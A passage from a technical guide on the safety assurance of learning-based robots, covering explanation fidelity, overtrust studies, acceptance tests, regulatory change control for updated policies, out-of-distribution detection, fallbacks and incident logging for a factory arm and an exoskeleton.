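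The images are important because a log of hand positions contains only the camera software's estimates. If the software placed the hand 4 centimetres too low, the robot's approach would look correct in the log even though it was aimed at the wrong place. The log should also include contacts that did not trigger an intervention, or it will omit accidents the safety layer missed.

If the log contains the inputs and the exact version of a frozen policy, an engineer can rerun the network later and create saliency maps or counterfactuals. If the policy chooses actions partly at random, the log must also contain the random numbers. Recording this data is better than recording a finished explanation, because a better explanation method may become available after an accident.

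### Readable from the start or explained afterwards

Some developers replace the network with a readable policy, while others keep the network and explain it. The main argument for a readable policy is that the robot follows the same rules the assessor reads, so the explanation cannot be wrong about what the robot will do. A decision tree that only describes a network may differ from it in the rare state that causes an accident. The main argument for keeping the network is that a readable policy may do the job worse, which can also lead to injuries.

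The evidence on performance varies by task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares neural networks with unpruned decision trees distilled from them.

| Simulated task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft, fixed thrust levels | 149 | 233 |
| Landing a spacecraft, variable thrust | 262 | 236 |
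| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees nearly matched the networks at balancing and lost about 10 per cent at landing with variable thrust. The tree did better than its network at the other landing task, but that network performed poorly. The tree lost 44 per cent of the reward at running, which requires coordinated control of several joints. The paper limited trees to a size of 1,024 because of the computation required, so a larger tree might have done better, but it would also have been harder to read.

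*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes, and those with enough nodes came close to the network's reward. A heat pump is easier to control than a robot because a room warms slowly and tolerates coarse adjustments.

These results suggest trying a tree for slow decisions with few inputs, such as choosing a speed limit or the level of assistance for a patient. Continuous torque control in an exoskeleton is more like the running task, so a tree would probably make the assistance worse. For the part-taking arm, which has nine inputs, a team can easily test in simulation whether a tree performs well enough.

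A readable policy matters less for the arm if its safety claim depends on the force monitor and speed limiter, because an assessor can read their few rules. It matters more where safety depends on the policy itself, as it may for an exoskeleton wearer's balance, but such a policy is also harder to build.

### Which methods are fast enough during motion

An explanation for someone beside a moving robot must be ready before it is needed and quick to understand. This section gives published timings only for Rieder and colleagues' method. The assessments of the other methods below are based on how much calculation each one needs.

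| Method | Calculation needed for each explanation | Use during motion |
|---|---|---|
| Motion signal | Read the planned destination | Yes |
| Event log | Store a few numbers | Yes, for later reading |
| Existing decision tree | Answer a few questions | Yes, if reduced to a short message |
| Reward decomposition | Run a small network for two actions | Fast enough to calculate, too slow to read |
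| Saliency map | Run the network once or many times, depending on the method | Possible for small networks, but hard to interpret quickly |
| Counterfactual | Search through many possible states | Usually after the robot has stopped |
| Tree for a shield's decision | Learn a new tree | No, unless prepared in advance |
| Summary of behaviour | Analyse many recorded attempts | No, prepare it before use |

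Rieder and colleagues' software took 1.3 to 17.4 seconds to learn a tree in the motorway tests, and a car or robot arm would have finished its movement by then. But each second-level tree covers a group of states, so a manufacturer could calculate all these trees beforehand and let the robot look up the right one. The worker would still see only a light or a few words, and the engineer could open the full tree after the shift.

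## Check that explanations are accurate and useful

An explanation may be wrong about the robot, and even an accurate one may not help anyone. A manufacturer should therefore test fidelity and usefulness separately. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what determines the policy's actions, and engineers can measure it without users. An explanation is useful if people who have it predict the robot's actions better, notice more of its errors or intervene sooner than people without it. Only a trial with people can show this.

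### Change the inputs and see whether the action changes

Suppose the arm that takes parts is moving down towards a palm, and a saliency ranking puts the hand's height first among the nine inputs and the gripper's sideways speed last. To test this, an engineer can raise the hand by 20 millimetres in the simulator, change nothing else and run the policy again. If the arm's next step changes by 8 millimetres, and a change in sideways speed alters it by only 0.2 millimetres, the ranking is right for that state. A ranking that looks sensible is still wrong if sideways speed has the larger effect.

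*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general method for testing whether an explanation is accurate. Researchers remove the inputs or states that the explanation marks as critical and measure how much the policy's performance drops. They also remove uncritical ones, which should make little difference. It helps to repeat the test with a random ranking, because removing almost any input may lower performance somewhat.

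Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check, because the engineer can make the stated change in the simulator and see whether the arm acts as predicted.

Explanations are harder to test when a policy uses camera images. If an engineer blacks out a patch of the image, the action may change because the network was never trained on such a picture, rather than because the patch mattered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that results also depend on the size of the patches and on what replaces them. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common tests, such as deleting or blurring pixels, often failed to separate valid maps from random ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect method, outscored leading methods on existing measures. These results come from networks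 that classify images, but tests of camera-based policies have the same weakness.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a suggestion to match the type of change to the task. For a handover, the tester could put a glove on the hand or move the part, since both produce pictures the robot might receive in use. Another check is to scramble the network's parameters and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Many methods have failed this check on image classifiers.

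### The warning from Atari games

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain RL policies that play Atari video games. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. Forty of the claims were explanations of a policy's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested some explanations themselves. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, which suggests that the policy has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey's team shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened if they moved one way and strengthened if they moved the other, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

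In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the score on the screen, as if the policy used it to navigate. Researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. Scores that jumped around made the policy play worse, but the maps stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The researchers also measured practically no relationship between how close enemies were and how much saliency they attracted, although saliency had seemed to increase as enemies approached.

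These experiments covered one type of network and two games, so they do not prove that every saliency map is misleading, but they support Atrey and colleagues' advice to treat a map as a source of ideas to test. The team recommends stating what is salient, what the policy has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow. For the handover, an engineer might write that the map highlights the part because the policy has learned to find it, so the gripper will follow the part to the fingertips. Moving the part would test both the explanation and the policy's aim.

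### How 98 per cent agreement can hide a dangerous error

When a decision tree summarises a policy network for an assessor, fidelity is the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. The invented example below uses 10,000 recorded states of the part-taking arm.

| State | Recorded | Tree agrees with network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper slow or far from the hand | 9,900 | 9,780 | 98.8% |
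| Gripper fast and within 5 cm of the hand | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All states | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

Suppose that in the 80 dangerous disagreements the tree slows the arm down and the network does not. The assessor reads in the tree that the arm slows down near a hand, and the 98 per cent agreement seems to confirm this, although the network breaks the rule in four out of five cases where it applies. Building the tree to agree with the network as often as possible does little to correct this, because these cases make up only 1 per cent of the data.

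The developer should therefore report agreement separately for each dangerous group of states, and use the simulator to produce enough of them. A hundred states are too few to support a claim of 99 per cent agreement, and states from the same approach are not independent. Disagreement is more serious when the tree is more cautious than the network, because it can lead an assessor to approve a dangerous policy, whereas a less cautious tree would only cause a false alarm. For actions that vary continuously, the developer has to decide beforehand how close two speeds must be to count as the same.

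Agreement also varies in published work. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* used decision trees to copy the behaviour of a simulated medic and engineer in a search-and-rescue task. The trees were 100 per cent accurate for both roles when behaviour was fixed, but 83 per cent accurate for the engineer when searching. The average over all six combinations of role and behaviour, about 92 per cent, would hide this difference.

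### What studies with people have measured

In recent studies, explanations most clearly help people find the cause of a failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of a computer-controlled character that failed to make coffee in a simple game because the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. The 33 people in the control group saw the video and four still images. The other 37 also saw generated pictures of the scene the policy would have needed to act correctly. Everyone then chose the cause from 16 possible combinations of object and event.

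People shown the generated pictures were right in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for the control group (odds ratio 5.1). In the hardest case, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per case, which is acceptable for an engineer studying a failure afterwards but far too slow for a worker beside a moving arm.

The size of the effect may not carry over to robots. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each policy on one fixed layout, so the generated picture probably resembled the scene before the tampering, and people could look for the difference. A handover policy trained with thousands of hand positions has no single training scene for the picture to resemble.

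Teaching people to predict a robot's behavior has proved harder. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) adapted a method from mathematics lessons, in which pupils correct a wrong answer and explain the mistake. Participants watched simulated robots cross a grid and then predicted their routes in new layouts. A control group only made predictions, a second group also explained its reasoning, and a third corrected wrong routes and explained the errors. Thirty-nine people took the first test, and 30 took a second test one or two days later.

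The results do not establish better retention, although the thesis's abstract states that the findings suggest it. Between the two tests, changes in the number of correct routes (p = 0.59) and in the cost of errors (p = 0.23) did not differ significantly between groups, and the data supported none of the six hypotheses. With only eight to twelve people per group in the later test, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The choice of task made a clearer difference, as people made much smaller errors with a robot taxi than with a robot whose costs were more finely balanced. For a manufacturer, simplifying the arm's behaviour may therefore do more than improving the training course.

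Other studies measure people's impressions. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) had 92 people watch videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses. In two groups, one robot gave reasons for its moves and the other only announced them. In the control group, neither gave reasons.

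People rated the robots that gave reasons as more human-like than their opponents (an average of 12.4 points against 11.0). Both explaining robots also scored higher for liveliness (15.7 and 15.3) than the blue robots that gave no reasons (12.4 and 12.1). They did not score significantly higher than the red ones, so colour or voice may explain part of this difference. Perceived competence, intelligence and safety did not differ significantly.

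Ambsdorf and colleagues produced the reasons by applying twelve hand-written rules after the policy had chosen its move. The explanations could therefore sound convincing without describing how the network had chosen. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict a move or find an error, so the study cannot show whether explanations make a robot safer to work with.

Two other study designs are closer to what a manufacturer needs. Shefin and colleagues asked people to predict what the robot would do next in the states with the highest estimated risk, and whether it would reach its goal safely. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people had to find out which event made a simulated driver switch to a different policy. The second study had only 13 participants in two unequal groups, but a planted fault is a good test because the researchers know the right answer.

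None of these studies measured whether a person beside a real robot intervened in time, so the manufacturer has to test that with its own robot.

### Why more trust is not success

People may follow a robot that they have good reason to doubt. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let people see how a robot behaved in an ordinary task before a staged emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the participants all followed the robot in the emergency, even after it had made mistakes. While they were in a conference room, researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, although there was a doorway with exit signs nearby.

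According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had distrusted a robot that made mistakes. A calm online study may therefore predict the opposite of what people do under pressure. The studies by Singh, Narayan and Ambsdorf were all online.

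The evacuation experiment does not show that explanations cause overtrust, because it tested whether people followed a robot's directions, not how they responded to explanations. The coffee study gives more direct reason for concern, since people who saw the generated pictures reported more trust than the control group, although both groups had watched the same character fail in all four cases. If the manufacturer counted higher trust as success, it would be rewarding people for trusting a robot that does not work.

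The aim should be appropriate reliance, which means people rely on the robot when it is right and intervene when it is wrong. In the following invented trial, two groups of clinicians each supervise an exoskeleton in 100 situations, 20 of which contain a planted fault.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in which the clinician intervened | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Normal situations left to continue | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
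| Correct decisions | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

Both groups make the right decision equally often, but clinicians with the explanation miss 14 faults, while those without it miss 8. The manufacturer therefore has to count missed faults and unnecessary stops separately. An intervention after the patient has fallen counts as a missed fault. The concern is realistic, because *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of AI that supports clinical decisions, cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

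### Whether validation makes explanations unnecessary

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help clinicians decide about individual patients. They say developers should rely instead on rigorous validation, which here means testing whether the system works for the people who will use it.

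They argue that clinicians have to fill gaps in an explanation with intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the clinician may assume that the network recognised the kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same area. The map can therefore be reassuring whether the network is right or wrong. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues similarly caution against requiring explanations that software produces after the fact. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that they call the false impression of insight "ersatz understanding".

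Heat maps have also performed poorly in practice. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which tools that used heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at spotting signs of disease. Another argument is that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, provided trials show they work.

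Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, agree that explanations cannot replace validation, but see no need to choose between them. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may not resemble ordinary patients. Explanations can help developers reject an implausible model before a trial, and help users report faults that the trial missed. Cinà's team also argues that the problem with individual explanations mostly affects images. Clinicians can't interpret a single pixel, but they understand a glucose level and can judge whether it should matter to the prediction.

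The argument for validation holds for robots. Tests of the force monitor support the claim that the arm stays within 50 newtons, and a convincing explanation of the policy doesn't strengthen that claim. Cinà and colleagues' argument for using explanations in debugging also holds, as long as engineers test each explanation as Atrey's team recommends. The coffee study also supports this use.

Their claim about meaningful inputs is only partly true. If a display shows a thigh angle of 90 degrees while the patient is standing upright, the clinician can see that a sensor has failed. Judging from the angle whether the torque was right is much harder, and clinicians may also mistake a correlation for a cause. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that none of the studies using explanation methods had comprehensively validated their explanations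 with clinicians. The review covers only one field of medicine, but it shows how easily developers can leave this step out.

Ghassemi's team distinguishes explanations of individual decisions from those of general behaviour. For robots, this distinction matters less than whether someone can check the explanation before acting on it. An accident investigation concerns a single action, but the investigator has time to rerun the logged state with different inputs. A clinician cannot do this while a patient is in the middle of a step, so an untested explanation at that moment may well do more harm than good.

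### Acceptance criteria for the arm and the exoskeleton

*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's output the same. The outcomes it suggests measuring include error detection, whether people accept and reject the output appropriately, time and workload. The criteria below apply this approach to the two robots. The numbers are illustrative, and the manufacturer should set its own before the trial.

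| Test | Part-taking arm | Hip exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of inputs | Changing the two top-ranked inputs affects the action more than changing two random ones in 95% of test states | The same, in every phase of the step |
| Summary of the policy | At least 99% agreement when the gripper is fast and near a hand | At least 99% agreement in each phase, and separately during stumbles |
| Live signal | The marked area contains the gripper's next path in 99% of movements, including those that the shield changes | When the display gives a 70% chance of reaching the next stair, patients reach it in 65 to 75% of attempts |
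| Prediction | Workers correctly point to the arm's next destination in 95% of trials | Clinicians correctly predict in 90% of trials whether assistance will continue, fall or stop |
| Planted faults | More workers withdraw in time with the signal than without it | Clinicians catch more sensor faults and unsuitable patients before the next activity starts |
| Faults that the signal misses | Workers withdraw as often as they do without the signal | Clinicians intervene as often as they do without the display |
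| Unnecessary interventions | No more than without the signal | No more than without the display |

The test with faults that the signal misses is the most likely to reveal overtrust. For example, the light may show that the cameras have found the hand while the arm is heading for the wrong part of it. Workers who have learned to watch the light may stop watching the gripper. The test should therefore come after a long period in which the signal was right, and it should use an instrumented dummy hand instead of the worker's own.

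The manufacturer can still ask people how much they trust the robot, but if a signal raises trust and people then miss more faults, the manufacturer should redesign or remove the signal. If the safety case assumes that someone will understand the signal and act on it, a manufacturer that removes it also needs another way to control the hazard.

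## Control updates and learning after deployment

Test results apply only to the policy that was tested. If the manufacturer retrains the part-taking arm to cope better with gloves, the new policy may be worse with bare hands. The manufacturer therefore has to decide before the first sale whether the policy may change, who may change it and which tests each change requires.

### Frozen, versioned and continuing learning

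A frozen policy keeps the same parameters throughout its life, although it is unclear whether the Machinery Regulation counts it as "self-evolving". A versioned policy also stays fixed during use, but the manufacturer occasionally retrains it and releases a new version. A robot with continuing learning changes its own policy while it works.

| | Evidence that stays valid | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
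| Frozen policy | All of it, while the robot, its surroundings and its users stay within the operating conditions | Camera accuracy, braking and contact force, at regular intervals and after repairs |
| Versioned policy | Tests of safety functions that do not use the policy, if the update leaves them unchanged | Every test of the policy, including success rate, robustness and the fidelity of explanations |
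| Continuing learning | The same safety function tests, and any test or proof that covers every policy the robot could learn | Checks of the current policy, often enough to catch a harmful change |

Updating the arm's policy does not affect the evidence for the force monitor, the speed limiter or the gripper. But the claim that the policy completes 99 per cent of handovers needs new evidence, which requires another 5,382 handovers if the test allows no failures.

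Continual learning is harder to test because the policy may change after the test. The manufacturer can make testing manageable by freezing the network and letting the robot adjust only a few parameters within fixed limits, so that testers can cover the whole permitted range. Each added parameter doubles the number of combinations of extreme values, from four with two parameters to 2¹² = 4,096 with the twelve settings of the powered knee prosthesis. Even testing all of these could miss the most dangerous combination, which may lie between the extremes.

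### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA review planned changes in advance, together with the device. The manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

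1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it must achieve. It states whether software makes the change automatically, and whether the change applies to every device or only to one clinic or patient.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance and release the update.
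3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA's December 2024 edition gives more detailed advice, though manufacturers should check it against the current text. It recommends keeping to a small number of specific changes, and suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" for changes that software makes automatically. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one, because small losses can add up over several updates. Suppose an exoskeleton detects 99.5 per cent of stumbles, and each update is allowed to lower this by up to 0.3 percentage points compared with the previous version. After five updates, the rate could be 98 per cent, even though every version passed.

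If a new version misses its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer also has to follow the protocol exactly. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company plans to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but then has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission even though its plan included the retraining. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission too.

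Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans, according to research reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA may issue more guidance on robots, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI and surgical robots are among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

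### An exoskeleton that adapts to one patient

Suppose a hip exoskeleton has a frozen network and adapts to its wearer by changing two numbers. A gain between 0.6 and 1.2 multiplies the torque, and a time shift of up to 50 milliseconds makes the assistance earlier or later. Before selling the device, the manufacturer tests the four extreme combinations and several settings in between on patients with the impairments it is sold for. A conventional limiter caps the torque at 12 newton metres, the most the policy can command at a gain of 1.2. The FDA authorises this range of settings as part of the plan.

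One patient starts with a gain of 0.8. After each session, the software changes the gain by at most 0.05 and keeps the change if the patient then walks more evenly. After six sessions, the gain is 1.0. The manufacturer does not need to make a new submission because every setting was within the authorised range. The software records each change, and the clinician can restore an earlier setting.

Other patients reach a gain of 1.2, and the manufacturer proposes a new maximum of 1.5, which would raise the highest torque to 15 newton metres. The plan does not include this change, so the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Until then, the software must refuse any gain above 1.2. Existing tests remain valid for gains up to 1.2, but the manufacturer has to repeat the tests of strap pressure, stumbles and the torque limiter at the new maximum. It also has to test the fallback again,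 because a wearer loses more support when 15 newton metres fade than when 12 do.

A patient who stays at the maximum gain should also see a clinician, because the software may be compensating for a loose strap or a worsening gait, which more torque would not fix.

### Substantial modification of a factory robot

Under EU machinery law, the test is instead whether someone has made a "substantial modification" after the sale. According to the industrial supplier item, a change is substantial if it creates new or higher risks that the manufacturer did not foresee and that simple measures cannot eliminate. This is a paraphrase, so a company should use the Machinery Regulation's own definition in a close case.

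Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) explains that whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. These include a new conformity assessment, although Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* notes that the assessment may have to cover only the modification.

For the part-taking arm, the outcome depends on who changes what:

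- The manufacturer releases a retrained policy and leaves the force and speed limits alone. If its original risk assessment covered such updates, this is probably not a substantial modification.
- A factory retrains the arm to take knives instead of screws. The blade is a new hazard, and a 50-newton limit does not prevent cuts. The factory may well become the manufacturer of the modified machine.
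- A factory raises the speed limit from 250 to 400 millimetres per second. In the spring model, the impact force rises by 60 per cent, so the old force measurements no longer support the safety claim.

Several companies may also modify the same machine. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that each company is responsible for its own part, and recommends an overall risk assessment. Suppose one company installs a slower camera and another a faster gripper. Each change may be harmless alone, but together they may leave the arm too little time to stop. The factory should therefore make one person responsible for approving every change.

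### What to monitor

Monitoring can reveal problems that the tests missed, but every count needs a denominator, such as 1,000 handovers or 100 hours of walking.

| What to count | What an increase may mean | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-layer interventions | The policy is getting worse, or people are behaving differently | A blocked sensor can lower the count |
| Near misses, such as a gripper within 5 cm of a face | An injury is becoming more likely | Staff may report fewer when they are busy or fear blame |
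| Peak and sustained forces | Parts are heavier, joints are worn or the approach is harder | An average hides a few hard contacts |
| Human overrides | People see errors, or do not understand the robot | A low count may mean that people trust the robot too much |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The robot is leaving its operating conditions | The detector may be badly adjusted |

Suppose the arm's old policy triggered the force monitor 5 times per 1,000 handovers, and a new version triggers it 12 times in its first 1,000. If the rate had not changed and the triggers were independent, the probability of 12 or more would be about 0.5 per cent. The manufacturer should return to the old version while engineers look for the cause. The engineers should first check whether all 12 triggers involved the same worker, since they would then not be independent.

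Rolling back to an old version is safe only if that version still works with the current sensors and hardware. The FDA guidance suggests setting rollback criteria in advance, tracking adverse events separately for each update, and looking for patient groups for whom performance has dropped.

### Detect unfamiliar inputs

One common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading lies from the training data:

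d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current set of inputs, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. For two inputs, z₁ and z₂, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with a correlation of ρ, this becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

When someone walks, one thigh moves forward as the other moves back, so suppose the correlation between the two thigh angles is −0.9. If one thigh is 1.5 standard deviations forward and the other 1.5 back, d² is about 2.4. If both are 1.5 forward, perhaps because the wearer is sitting down, d² is 45. Checking each angle separately would reveal nothing unusual in either case.

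The software raises an alarm when d² exceeds a threshold c. If the inputs follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of normal readings that trigger an alarm is e^(−c/2). The table shows the trade-off for an exoskeleton that takes 100 readings a second.

| Threshold c | False alarms per hour | Both thighs 1 standard deviation forward (d² = 20) | Both thighs 1.5 forward (d² = 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
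| 9.2 | 3,600 | Detected | Detected |
| 13.8 | 360 | Detected | Detected |
| 25.6 | 1 | Missed | Detected |

Real walking data do not follow a bell curve, so the manufacturer should choose the threshold using recordings from people whose data it did not use to calculate μ and Σ. Successive readings are similar, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. For camera images, developers usually calculate the distance from a network's internal values instead of the pixels.

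The detector cannot determine whether an action is safe. It may flag a patient who walks in an unusual but harmless way, yet miss a dangerous torque that the policy chooses in a familiar situation. It may also miss a sensor stuck at a normal value.

### Pass control to the fallback

An exoskeleton that drops its assistance at every false alarm would itself be dangerous, so the manufacturer can use two thresholds. In this example, the process might be as follows:

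1. If d² exceeds 13.8, the software records the reading and pauses any adaptation, but the policy keeps control.
2. If d² exceeds 25.6 in five successive readings, separate conventional software stops accepting the policy's commands.
3. That software identifies the phase of the step with its own sensors and starts the safe fallback for that phase.
4. The policy stays disconnected until the wearer is stable and a clinician restores it. Otherwise, control could switch back and forth while d² hovers around the threshold.

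Waiting for five readings filters out brief noise but takes about 50 milliseconds. At 251 degrees per second, the highest hip speed measured in the trials described earlier, the thigh moves about 13 degrees in that time. The torque limiter has to protect the wearer during this delay.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. The fallback must also work when authorisation ends without any fault or hazard, for example when a therapist closes a session while the patient is mid-step.

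### Learn from workers' feedback

Robots can also learn from the people around them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings, corrections or choices between two behaviours become part of the reward. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of RLHF in robots that work with people. Most studies that tested realistic robots or simulations were small, and the review lists ten of the 20 studies as having fewer than 25 participants. The participants in the larger studies did not represent the people who would use the robots. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety.

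The researchers then ran an experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects from crates while a humanoid robot carried the crates past them and two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance. Twenty-three people gave feedback whenever they wanted, while the software asked the other 21 for feedback after every third crate.

| | Feedback when the person chose | Feedback when the software asked |
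|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Average share of positive ratings | 78% | 93% |

Ratings that people chose to give were a better measure of how safe they felt than ratings the software requested. The estimated difference was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, but its size is very uncertain (95 per cent credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). The evidence that voluntary ratings also tracked physical danger was weak, because the credible interval for that effect included zero.

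The software prompted participants for feedback just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. The robots always stopped whenever they were within a metre of someone, so participants may have considered the distance sufficient even when they felt uneasy. Coroiu and colleagues recruited participants at their own institute and did not train a robot on the ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether voluntary feedback produces a safer policy. They also excluded four people who gave no feedback, but a factory cannot exclude such workers and should not treat their silence as approval.

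A robot that learns from workers' complaints can learn the wrong behaviour if some problems go unreported. Suppose a robot arm loses 10 points for each thumbs-down and gains 1 point for approaching faster during a handover. The slow approach startles workers in 2 per cent of handovers and the fast one in 20 per cent. If workers give a thumbs-down every time they are startled, the fast approach loses an average of 1.8 more points per handover than the slow one. This outweighs the 1-point gain, so the policy stays slow. If busy workers report only half of these incidents, the fast approach loses only 0.9 more points, and the policy learns to be fast.

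Workers can also press the wrong button, or blame the arm for a part that was already damaged. The manufacturer should therefore collect feedback on site but retrain the policy elsewhere, and test the result as a new version. Engineers can compare ratings with the recorded forces and distances, and ask workers about any ratings that don't match the recordings. Feedback may influence the arm's speed or direction of approach, but it should never loosen a safety limit, no matter how many people rate a hard contact as acceptable.

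### Records for an incident investigation

The explanatory log already described records what the robot sensed and did. If the policy can change, investigators also need to reconstruct how it came to behave that way:

- every earlier version of the policy and its settings, with the dates of use
- the training data, reward formula, simulator version and random seed for each version
- all test results, including failed attempts, and the name of whoever approved the release
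- each human rating or correction used in training, when the person gave it and whether the software had asked for it
- the detector's distances and thresholds, and every alarm
- whether the policy, the safety layer, the fallback or a person had control at each moment
- repairs, camera calibrations and changes to the workplace.

Gill-Lakhowal adds three items: how quickly a withdrawal of authorisation reaches the motors, who approved the robot's response to the withdrawal, and what the robot was authorised to do throughout the action. A log of only the stop command would not show whether the motors stopped too late.

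It is feasible to store every version of the policy even if the arm keeps learning. The policy has roughly 70,000 parameters, or about 280 kilobytes at four bytes each, so saving a copy after each of 800 handovers in a shift would take about 224 megabytes. After an accident, staff should switch off learning and copy the records before anyone restarts the robot, because further learning could overwrite the policy that caused the injury.
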